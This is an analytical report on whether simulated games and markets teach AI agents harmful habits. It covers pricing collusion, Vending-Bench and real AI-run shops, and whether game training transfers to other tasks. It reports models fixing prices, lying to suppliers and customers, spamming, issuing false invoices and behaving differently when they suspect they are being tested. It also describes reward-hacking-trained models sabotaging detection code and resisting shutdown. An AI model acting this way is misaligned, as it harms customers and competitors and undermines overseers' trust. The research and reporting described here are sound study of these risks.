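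Drinkall doesn't claim that the test predicts how specially adapted military systems behave, and much stronger models have replaced the three it tested. But the differences between those three show that the choice of model can affect how many civilians a proposed plan would endanger. The models did not learn from the simulated crises, so the experiment is no evidence that play made them more violent. It used an abstract conflict to measure a harmful tendency, which a game can do even if it is poor training for soldiers or machines.

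## Can simulated trade teach harmful commercial behaviour?

Trade is a harder test of the makers' claim than combat. A drone needs sensing and physics that Neural MMO doesn't have, but a pricing program for an online shop can take in rivals' prices as numbers and output a price. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI-run firms, cites research that found automatic repricing programs widespread among sellers on Amazon. Much of the competition there is already between programs, so a trading game may leave out less of the real task than a combat game does.

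### What agents traded in 2022

The best record of trade in Neural MMO comes from the 2022 competition. Each game had 16 teams of eight agents, and most participants trained their agents by reinforcement learning. A team earned 10 points for surviving longest and 0.5 for every opponent it defeated. Gold earned no points, so trading was worthwhile only if it helped agents live longer or fight better.

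*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* reports that agents still traded, tending to keep weapons and healing potions and sell other supplies to free inventory space. They usually asked more for higher-level weapons and tools, but seemed to discount the best tools, which the organisers attribute to a lack of buyers. The organisers write that these "human-like trading behaviors" surprised them. They had no recordings of human play to give participants, so even the agents that learned by imitation copied another trained policy rather than people.

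The evidence consists of prices and quantities for each type of item, and the organisers ran no experiment to find out why a price fell. None of the behaviour they describe is harmful. Keeping what one needs and charging more for scarce items is ordinary trade, and the organisers mention no cartels. A cartel would be difficult to maintain among 128 agents that are also trying to kill one another, but harmful pricing has emerged in a much simpler market.

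### Two programs that learn not to compete

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two firms. Each sells one product, which costs 1 to make. In every period both firms set their prices at the same moment, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. Firm 1's share of the customers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

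where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The cheaper firm attracts more customers, but not all of them, because the products differ a little.

If the firms compete, both charge about 1.47. At that level neither can earn more by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. For 1,000 potential customers per period, the formula gives these profits:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
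|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 222 | 222 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 337 | 337 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 410 | 202 |

Both firms earn more when they both charge 1.92 than when they both charge 1.47, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. If Firm 1 lowers its price to 1.66, it gains 410 − 337 = 73 in that period. If both firms then charge 1.47 for one period as punishment before returning to 1.92, Firm 1 loses 337 − 222 = 115 in the punishment period. The programs weight the next period's profit at 95 per cent of current profit, so the loss counts as 109, which is more than the gain. High prices can therefore last as long as each firm expects the other to punish a cut.

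The researchers didn't program this strategy. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. The table has a row for every pair of prices the firms could have charged in the last period and a column for every price the program could charge next. With 15 permitted prices, this makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run profit from charging price a after the pair of prices s. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

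new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + 0.95 × highest Q in the next row).

The number α determines how quickly new experience replaces old estimates. At first the programs often pick prices at random, but over time they settle on those with the highest estimates. They can't send each other messages, and they don't know the demand formula.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated

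Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 under monopoly. Across most settings the programs ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.85, each firm in the example would earn about 320 instead of 222.

High profits alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program then cut its own price, and over the next few periods both prices rose back to roughly their old level. This response is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

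The toy market is far more abstract than Neural MMO, since it contains only two prices. It shows that abstraction does not prevent an agent from learning a strategy that would harm real customers. The strategy might not be illegal, because competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and these programs never made one.

Two results limit what the experiment implies for real markets. First, adding firms weakened the effect. In the main setting, Δ fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Second, the programs learned very slowly, needing about 850,000 periods on average, or more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its price once a day. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) mentions long training as a practical barrier to such programs, along with the risk that competitors exploit them.

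### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority, which gives researchers unusually detailed data. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but the researchers didn't know which stations had bought it. They inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to rivals.

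Stations that appeared to adopt the software raised their margins by about 9 per cent on average, but stations without nearby competitors gained nothing. In areas with two competing stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the programs slowly learned to stop competing.

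The study can't establish that the software learned to keep prices high. The researchers saw prices but not the software, so they couldn't check whether it learned at all or what its developers had built into it. Prices could also stay high without any learning. If both stations can match a price cut within minutes, a cut wins hardly any customers, so neither has much reason to make one. Stations that buy software may also differ from those that don't. Assad and colleagues tried to correct for this by using brand-level adoption decisions, which a single station's local conditions influence less.

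The German data make it plausible that pricing software weakened competition, and the simulation provides one possible reason. But nobody has shown that the stations' software was trained in a simulated market, so the German case is weak evidence on whether a simulator can produce a harmful product.

### Language models that set prices

Language models remove the problem of slow learning because they have a good deal of business knowledge before they set their first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 into a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each period, an agent received the recent prices and profits and its own notes from earlier periods, then wrote down its plans and chose a price. Its instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

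The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, compared with 850,000 for Q-learning. When the researchers added a reminder to the instructions that a cheaper product sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Agents without the reminder wrote more about avoiding a price war. A shop owner could give either set of instructions without intending to fix prices.

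This experiment differs from Q-learning in that GPT-4's weights stayed the same throughout, so the market didn't train the model in the usual sense. The agents applied what they had learned from human writing to the prices they saw, and the simulation revealed that tendency.

Other researchers have extended the result to different markets. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms selling several goods divided the market between them, even though they couldn't communicate directly. It also reports work by Affonso (2026) on shopping assistants, in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the assistants' biases at the consumer's expense.

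The main objection, raised in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), is that most of these studies use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Real firms buy different models, write their own instructions and have different information. Two copies of GPT-4 may settle on the same high price because they reason alike, but a cautious model and an aggressive one would not do so as easily. The paper therefore uses a market in which the agents can differ and see only their own prices, sales and profits. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets of dissimilar language models. The objection is a good one, but it will weaken if many shops rent their pricing agents from the same few companies.

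### Manipulated markets

Another kind of misconduct occurs in financial markets, where a trader profits by misleading others about supply or demand. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) trained a trading program in an artificial stock market using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful strategies and recombines them. Mizuta did not give the program the goal of manipulating prices, but the algorithm found that manipulation was the most profitable strategy.

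A trader can learn to manipulate prices with fake orders only in a simulation where its own orders move the price. Neural MMO has that feature in a weak form, since agents see one another's offers. But only sellers name prices there, so an agent can't learn to feign demand by posting bids.

Simulated manipulation also helps the people who try to stop it. Regulators have few confirmed cases to learn from, and manipulators change their methods. In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) trained one network to disguise manipulative trading as normal activity and another to tell the two apart, and they used a simulated market to measure whether the disguised orders still had an effect. They wanted to generate unfamiliar examples to train better detectors. The work is directly dual-use, because a network that disguises manipulation to train a detector could in principle do the same for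 a manipulator. This kind of artificial market deserves more caution than Neural MMO, even though it has no weapons or deaths.

### A simulated vending machine

The AI safety company Andon Labs has had language models run both simulated and real shops, which allows a closer comparison. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 per day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

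Andon Labs based several of the difficulties on its experience with real machines. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. According to the model's instructions, the company will judge it "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

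Many models have behaved badly under these conditions. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it steered competitors to expensive suppliers. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, Opus 4.6 and two of its successors also lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and showed none of the other behaviour.

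A game from July 2026 shows how such a cartel can work. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus then matched the price, and Sol complained to the simulated management, which never intervened. Over the whole test, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times (2026).

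Unlike Calvano and colleagues' programs, these models could discuss a price in plain English. They made an explicit agreement, which is much closer to the price fixing that the law forbids. The agreement was also less stable, because Sol treated it as a trap for the others.

Newer models behave better in some respects but not all. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and failed to get. The other supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

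Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. The samples are small, with six solo runs per model and four arena games, but they are enough to show that switching models can remove one kind of misconduct and leave another.

A model didn't have to be dishonest to succeed in the simulation. GPT-6 Astra made the most money, $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. This makes the other models' lies more informative about the models themselves.

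Losing money may further tempt agents to act harmfully. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose simulated businesses often went bankrupt. They report that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the ways out of financial trouble were often harmful. The study is a position paper that argues for preventing crime by AI agents, and both the businesses and the temptations were artificial.

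### Real shops and real money

The first real shops run by AI gave the opposite impression. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. Anthropic recalled, when it started a second phase with a newer model, that staff had persuaded the AI to sell products such as tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked the AI running a later machine in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock.

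Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) finds that the company's own agents regularly put pleasing customers before profit. None made a meaningful profit, even with frequent help from the company's staff. This eagerness to please in the office seems hard to reconcile with ruthless trading in the simulation.

Some of the difference comes from the set-up. Simulated customers mostly respond to prices, while staff at an AI company and a newsroom tested the shopkeeper for fun. A single machine in an office also has no nearby competitor to form a cartel with, so the absence of price fixing in these shops isn't evidence that the model would have refused to fix prices. The models differed too, as the office shop ran on Sonnet 3.7, which is much older than the models that formed cartels.

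In later experiments with real money, models' behaviour came closer to the simulated misconduct. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had never done. The researchers cancelled all the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them mass emails. Most of the models spent most of their time asleep, which no one would have expected from Vending-Bench.

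On 5 December 2026 Andon Labs published a larger test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five real businesses, with $1,000 per business. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money, $2,742 in total. Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date.

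Vending-Bench was thus a poor guide to real profits. An earlier version of Astra had turned $500 into more than $15,000 in the simulation, but the newer one failed to make any real sales in 77 hours. The comparison is rough, because founding a business is harder than running a vending machine, and 77 hours is much shorter than the simulated year. Andon Labs' real shops have struggled over longer periods too. Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before GPT replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop that had no customers and was quickly losing money.

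The simulation did better at predicting that some models would deceive people when told to make money. Qwen's invoices and Gemini's birth dates differ from an invented supplier quote, but in each case a model stated something false because it was useful. The instructions may explain part of the variation. The worst real conduct followed an order to make as much money as possible, much like the one in Vending-Bench, while the businesses with explicit rules produced milder offences. The models and tasks also differed, so nobody can say how much the rules contributed. Price fixing remains untested because none of these real businesses had AI rivals to fix prices with.

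### When a model recognises the simulation

A model may also behave differently because it knows the shop isn't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, describes how Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and remembered details from the paper about it. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and ranked twelfth.

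A model that believes trade is simulated may behave worse or better than it would in a real shop. It might cheat freely because it thinks it is playing a game, or behave well because it expects someone to be watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence that models behave better when they think they are being watched. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying that the test measured behaviour, the rate dropped to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the task did not involve trade.

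In a TechFeed quote, Andon Labs' co-founder argues that nobody has shown that models distinguish simulation from reality the way people distinguish video games from life. That is a reason to take simulated misconduct seriously, but it doesn't show that models would misbehave the same way in a real shop.

### From a harmful strategy to a working product

All of these simulations revealed harmful strategies, but revealing a strategy is much easier than training a system that can carry it out for a real business. Calvano and colleagues' programs learned in their simulated market, but the result was a table of 3,375 numbers for two imaginary products. Vending-Bench doesn't train models, but records what an existing model does when given an opportunity.

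In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pricing programs that learned to collude, then tested them outside their training conditions, as would happen if a firm trained a program in a simulator and then used it in a real market. Collusion consistently broke down and prices returned to the competitive level, because the programs had adapted too closely to the particular rivals they had trained with. But collusion survived when the researchers restricted the strategies that the programs could use. Firms might therefore get such a program to work by coordinating the design of their software, but that coordination would itself be collusion.

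This result suggests that the trained policies from Neural MMO are not a danger to real markets. If collusion doesn't carry over between two versions of the same toy market, a policy that has learned to sell rations and fishing rods won't rig the price of petrol. A company that wanted a program to rig prices would model its own market from its own sales records, and would have no use for the rest of the game.

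The protection is weaker than in the case of flight because an agent needs few changes to move from a simulated market to a real one, and a language model needs almost none. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from Anthropic for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude, and such an agent can write to a real supplier in the same way as to a simulated one.

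Simulated shops are also becoming more realistic. Andon Labs now makes "digital clones", simulations that branch off from a real shop's current state, because models detect artificial settings and real shops are hard to reproduce. ZenML describes them as a way to test behaviour on a larger scale. A clone that scores a model by its profit could also be used to train one, and whatever the model learned there about refunds or rivals would apply to a real shop.

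## Do language models carry over what they learn in games?

A language model needs almost no new software to move from a simulated shop to a real one, but how much of its training would carry over is a separate question. The ethics paragraph in the Neural MMO paper dates from work with small networks that learn only from the game, and two features of language models weaken its argument.

Language models may carry over what they learn in games for two reasons. Games and real tasks both reach the model as text or images. The model has also already learned about weapons, haggling and bluffing from text before it plays, so game training can strengthen knowledge that it uses elsewhere. *SIMA 2* (2025), a report by a Google DeepMind team on its second multi-game agent, notes that early agents trained from scratch mostly failed outside their training settings, so researchers turned to networks that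 had already learned from large collections of text and images.

A shared interface doesn't guarantee transfer, because the same situation can be presented in very different ways. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the survival game Craftax in three formats. The model earned 11.4 per cent of the maximum reward with the map as a grid of text characters, 3.7 per cent with an image, and 0.3 per cent with a list of coordinates. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the results suggest that a change of format alone can remove most of a model's skill.

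### From Snake to mathematics

Several groups have trained language models on games and then tested them on something else, usually mathematics. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, on two games. In their version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model names the best and worst next moves. In the other game, the model sees two pictures of an object and decides whether the second shows it rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earns 1 point, and correct formatting earns 0.1. The training contained no equations, diagrams or worked solutions.

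After training on 36,000 examples of each game, the model's average on three maths tests that use pictures rose from 47.7 to 50.6 per cent. Its geometry score rose from 44.8 to 57.1 per cent. The largest gain was on CLEVR+, a set of arithmetic questions about scenes made of simple 3D shapes, from 54.9 to 81.7 per cent. The model also improved on five of seven Atari games it had never played, but 700 of the 998 additional points came from Ms. Pacman, and its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

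Two controls show that the model had to learn the game properly to benefit. When Xie and colleagues rewarded it for matching randomly chosen moves in Snake, its average score across mathematics, geometry and CLEVR+ hardly changed, going from 49.1 per cent before training to 49.4. The average fell to 47.2 per cent when they trained it to imitate correct answers instead of using reinforcement learning.

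Most of the improvement in mathematics, however, depended on advice in the prompts. The prompts for Snake included suggestions written by another language model, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, so the model practised a little mathematics while it played. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics score from 47.7 to 49.4 per cent with this advice, but only to 48.0 without it. The CLEVR+ score still rose to 80.4 per cent without the advice, so the game itself contributed to that improvement.

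### Poker, bargaining and self-play

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used games that are closer to conflict and trade. Its models played tic-tac-toe, a poker game with only three cards, and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which each values differently. All three games are zero-sum, so one player's win is the other's loss. A single model played both sides and learned only from the result.

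This kind of self-play is unstable because the two sides have unequal chances. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, and would collect credit for it even after playing badly. The researchers therefore subtract the usual result for that side of that game:

A = R − b,

where R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and b is a running average of R for the same role. If the first player averages 0.2, a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their score in mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Game training can evidently damage abilities outside the game as well as improve them.

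With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds gave nearly the same result. Training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7. Training it to play poker against itself raised the average to 43.4, but training it against a fixed opponent lowered the average to 33.4 or 29.6, depending on the opponent.

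The gains were much smaller for models that had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason. The three base models, which had not had this training, gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4. This suggests that the games partly replaced ordinary training that the base models lacked. The models people use at work have all had such training, so the smaller gains are the better guide to how much games would improve them.

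Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. In their poker game, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding and 2 by calling, so it should fold. A model that compares cases this way may do the same with the possible solutions of an equation. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify the texts. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of games late in training and in 71 per cent of mathematical solutions. Explicit expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. The explanation is plausible, but the figures can't establish that the models learned case-by-case analysis from poker, since mathematics also calls for it.

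A later project tries to produce transfer deliberately. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, worried that a model rewarded only for winning would learn rules that are useless elsewhere, such as which card beats which. They used the same three games but had GPT-4 read a sample of them and grade the reasoning. The learning signal becomes

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ,

where φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops over the course of the game. A win that would have counted as 0.8 counts as only 0.4 if φ is 0.5 and ψ is 0.

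Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 20 per cent, or from three of the 30 problems to six. Its score also rose by 10 points on a programming test and from 50 to 60 per cent on a second competition test. When Feng and colleagues reran the earlier self-play method with its published code, the trained model scored 45 per cent on the second competition test, below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported an increase from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent on that test. Results on such small tests depend a good deal on the details of a run.

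### Puzzles, boxes and a web shop

Some of the transfer is hard to explain by skill at the games. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of more than 100 programs that generate reasoning tasks and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the library's games and tested it on other categories. Its algebra score rose by 21.8 percentage points, to 45.6 per cent, and its score on cognition, a category that includes spatial tasks written as text, rose by 13.1 points. Its score on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, fell by 2.2 points.

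The model had barely learned the games. Its reward in training soon stopped rising, and in a related experiment, training on several games improved performance on an unfamiliar one only from 0 to 3.3 per cent. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the model learned to satisfy several constraints at once, which also helps in algebra. A simpler possibility is that it learned to put its answers in the required format, which earned a separate reward. The test counts only correct answers, but it may reject a correct one that the checking program can't read.

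*lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports a similarly odd result from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a simple version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The model's score on the puzzle size used in training rose only from 21.1 to 24.6, while its score on a simplified Tetris, which it had not practised, rose from 1.6 to 34.4. Its score on Blocksworld, a block-stacking planning task, rose from 34.0 to 44.9 when the task was described in words. With different prompting, the trained model did worse than before on Sokoban but kept most of the other gains. The researchers also trained a separate copy on Tetris, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues summarise the study as showing transfer from either game.

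One of the other tests was WebShop, a simulated online store where the model searches for items and buys them. Sokoban training raised the model's score from 37.9 to 43.8. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to commerce, but WebShop doesn't test bargaining or honesty.

GlyphBench, from September 2026, is the broadest of the experiments. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks, including mazes, arcade games and dungeon games with combat, all drawn with text characters. They then gave it 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, with three attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 56.04 to 63.48 per cent. A copy of the same model trained on mathematics reached 62.29 per cent, and one trained on programming reached 58.98 per cent.

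Part of that improvement may come from finishing more answers within the length limit. Before training, 22.55 per cent of the model's answers hit the limit, compared with 6.54 per cent afterwards. Some cut-off answers counted as correct, but if all of them had been wrong, accuracy among the completed answers would have fallen from 72 to 68 per cent. The newly completed answers were probably to harder problems, so even that drop wouldn't mean the model reasoned worse. Still, a model can gain several points on such a test by learning to give shorter answers.

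### Would other training have done the same?

The game-trained models improved on their tests, but so did models trained on other material. The table compares the two in cases where the researchers tested both. Within each row, all training began from the same model.

| Experiment | Test | Before (%) | After games (%) | After other training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Snake | CLEVR+ | 54.9 | 82.6 | 83.4 (visual reasoning problems) |
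| Liu and colleagues, three games | Eight reasoning tests | 34.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 (mathematics) |
| Stojanovski and colleagues, games and puzzles | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 | 52.9 (algorithmic tasks) |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 100 tasks | Reasoning Gym | 56.0 | 63.5 | 62.3 (mathematics) |

In every row, the other training did nearly as well as the games or better. The comparisons are imperfect. In the first row, for instance, the other figure is the best result from several models built by different teams, and some of these models may have practised on similar questions. Games did better only in GlyphBench, by 1.19 points, but its mathematics training used 100 fixed problems, while its games could generate new situations. Mathematics training did better when the models had less room to write their answers.

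Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and games are one convenient source of such problems. The controls with random moves and fixed opponents show that not every kind of training works. But the results give little reason to think that a game's theme much affects what a model gains from it.

The gains also have limits. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear change on seven recent mathematics competitions (78.55 per cent before and 78.42 after). On one test of repairing real software, the share of tasks solved fell from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent, and on another it rose from 8.0 to 8.9, but neither change was statistically clear. They ran each type of training only once, and they warn that the reasoning tasks may overlap with the model's original training data. Any such overlap can't produce a gain by itself, because the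 model had seen the same data before it played, but part of the gain could come from recalling that data more reliably.

These experiments all measure general reasoning, and none tests whether a model became better at planning an attack or cheating a customer. Better reasoning could help with both, as it does with most tasks, so the transfer is dual-use in a broad sense. The makers' argument from abstraction does not rule out this transfer, because training on tic-tac-toe and Snake changed mathematics exam results even though both games are much simpler than Neural MMO and resemble nothing in the exam. Someone who wanted to misuse a model would still gain little from training it on games, since mathematics problems would work about as well and stronger models are available for download.

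### From skills to habits

A language model might also carry over a disposition, such as a readiness to lie or attack when doing so is to its advantage. Dispositions need to be tested separately from capabilities, because a model can become more capable without becoming less honest, and vice versa.

The closest result from the game experiments comes from an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on their three games won 84.0 per cent of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 49.6 per cent before training. A copy trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no lying, won 79.9 per cent, and the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model won 75.5 per cent without any of this training. Most of the improvement therefore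 reflects general competence. The rules also require players to lie or to see through lies, so the score doesn't show whether the model would deceive somebody who had not agreed to play.

There is better evidence that bad habits can spread from training on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected over a thousand examples of it in small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained several models to imitate them. The models went on to exploit flaws in new tasks. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. It fantasised about ruling as a dictator, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the models learned from prepared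 examples rather than by trial and error.

Anthropic's researchers then found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on real tasks that the company had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to hide its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Because they had taught it the cheats in advance, the experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often models would learn to cheat in ordinary training.

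One of their remedies was to present the cheating as acceptable in the training instructions. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. What a model learns from an action therefore seems to depend on what the action means in context. Poker players know that bluffing is part of the game, so a model that learns to bluff in poker may not become dishonest elsewhere, but one that learns to break promises to a simulated supplier when no rule permits it might. This is an inference from programming tasks, and nobody has tested it in games.

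If it is right, a game's weapons are a poor guide to its risk. A peaceful puzzle with flawed scoring could teach worse habits than a combat game with sound scoring, because the model would learn to cheat and not just to win. Liu and colleagues list this danger among the limitations of their method, giving the example of exploiting a bug in a game's physics, but say they observed no significant cases. Such flaws can occur in any game with a score, however abstract.

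No one seems to have tested this question directly. The experiments with games measure reasoning, the reward hacking experiments don't use ordinary play, and the language models in war games and Vending-Bench didn't learn from what they did there. For a direct test, researchers could train copies of one model on two versions of a trading game that differ only in whether they reward deceit, and then compare how honest the copies are in unrelated work. A combat version could compare games that reward attacking with games that reward avoiding a fight. Researchers could run both experiments with the small models they already train on games in about a day.

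### Agents that are meant to leave the game

Some developers openly want their models to carry over what they learn in games. SIMA 2 plays commercial video games through the same interface as the first SIMA agent, but it is built on Google DeepMind's Gemini model. Like the first version, it learned from human players. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program can check. According to *SIMA 2*, the agent completes about twice as many tasks as its predecessor in the games it trained on and comes close to human players overall, though combat and gathering resources remain among its weaker skills. The team also tested it in games it had not trained on, including a Viking survival game with fighting, and in photorealistic worlds generated by another AI system.

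The developers trained SIMA 2 on a mix of gameplay and ordinary Gemini training data, which they found crucial for preserving the model's abilities in conversation and reasoning. As a result, SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French, German or Chinese, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. Knowledge from outside the game thus helped the model to act inside it. Transfer in the other direction, from games to robots, remains the team's long-term aim.

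A second programme uses EVE Online, which has much more in common with Neural MMO. It is a science-fiction MMO, launched in 2003, in which thousands of players share one universe, trade in an economy they run themselves, form alliances and go to war. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) describe Google DeepMind's partnership with the game's developer, Fenris Creations, to study agents that keep learning, remember events for longer than current models can, and plan over weeks, months or even years. They also list cooperation, competition, negotiation and economics among many players as challenges.

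The programme is to proceed in stages:

- The agents start in an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from live players.
- They then move to EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules players can partly reprogram, where the researchers want to study how people and agents live together.
- Only when the agents' abilities are "mature" would the companies consider bringing them into EVE Online itself and EVE Vanguard, a first-person game set in the same universe.

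This order makes sense because it protects the players. An agent that ruins a market or starts a war in the offline copy harms nobody, and the researchers can stop or restart it. In the second stage, an agent may deal with real people, who can lose time and in-game possessions if it deceives them. Hilmar Pétursson, the chief executive of Fenris Creations, argues that this contact with real people is a reason to experiment there, because people can learn to live with AI in a virtual world before they face the same questions in real life.

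Moufarek and Bolton call the offline copy a "safe sandbox" and say the long-term ambition is to apply what the company learns in games to real-world problems. These statements are compatible, because the sandbox limits what an agent can do during training, and the transfer happens afterwards. But the sandbox's safety is no evidence that what developers take out of it will be safe. If a Gemini-based agent learned in EVE that betraying an ally was advantageous, keeping the copy offline would protect the other players but would not remove the habit from the model.

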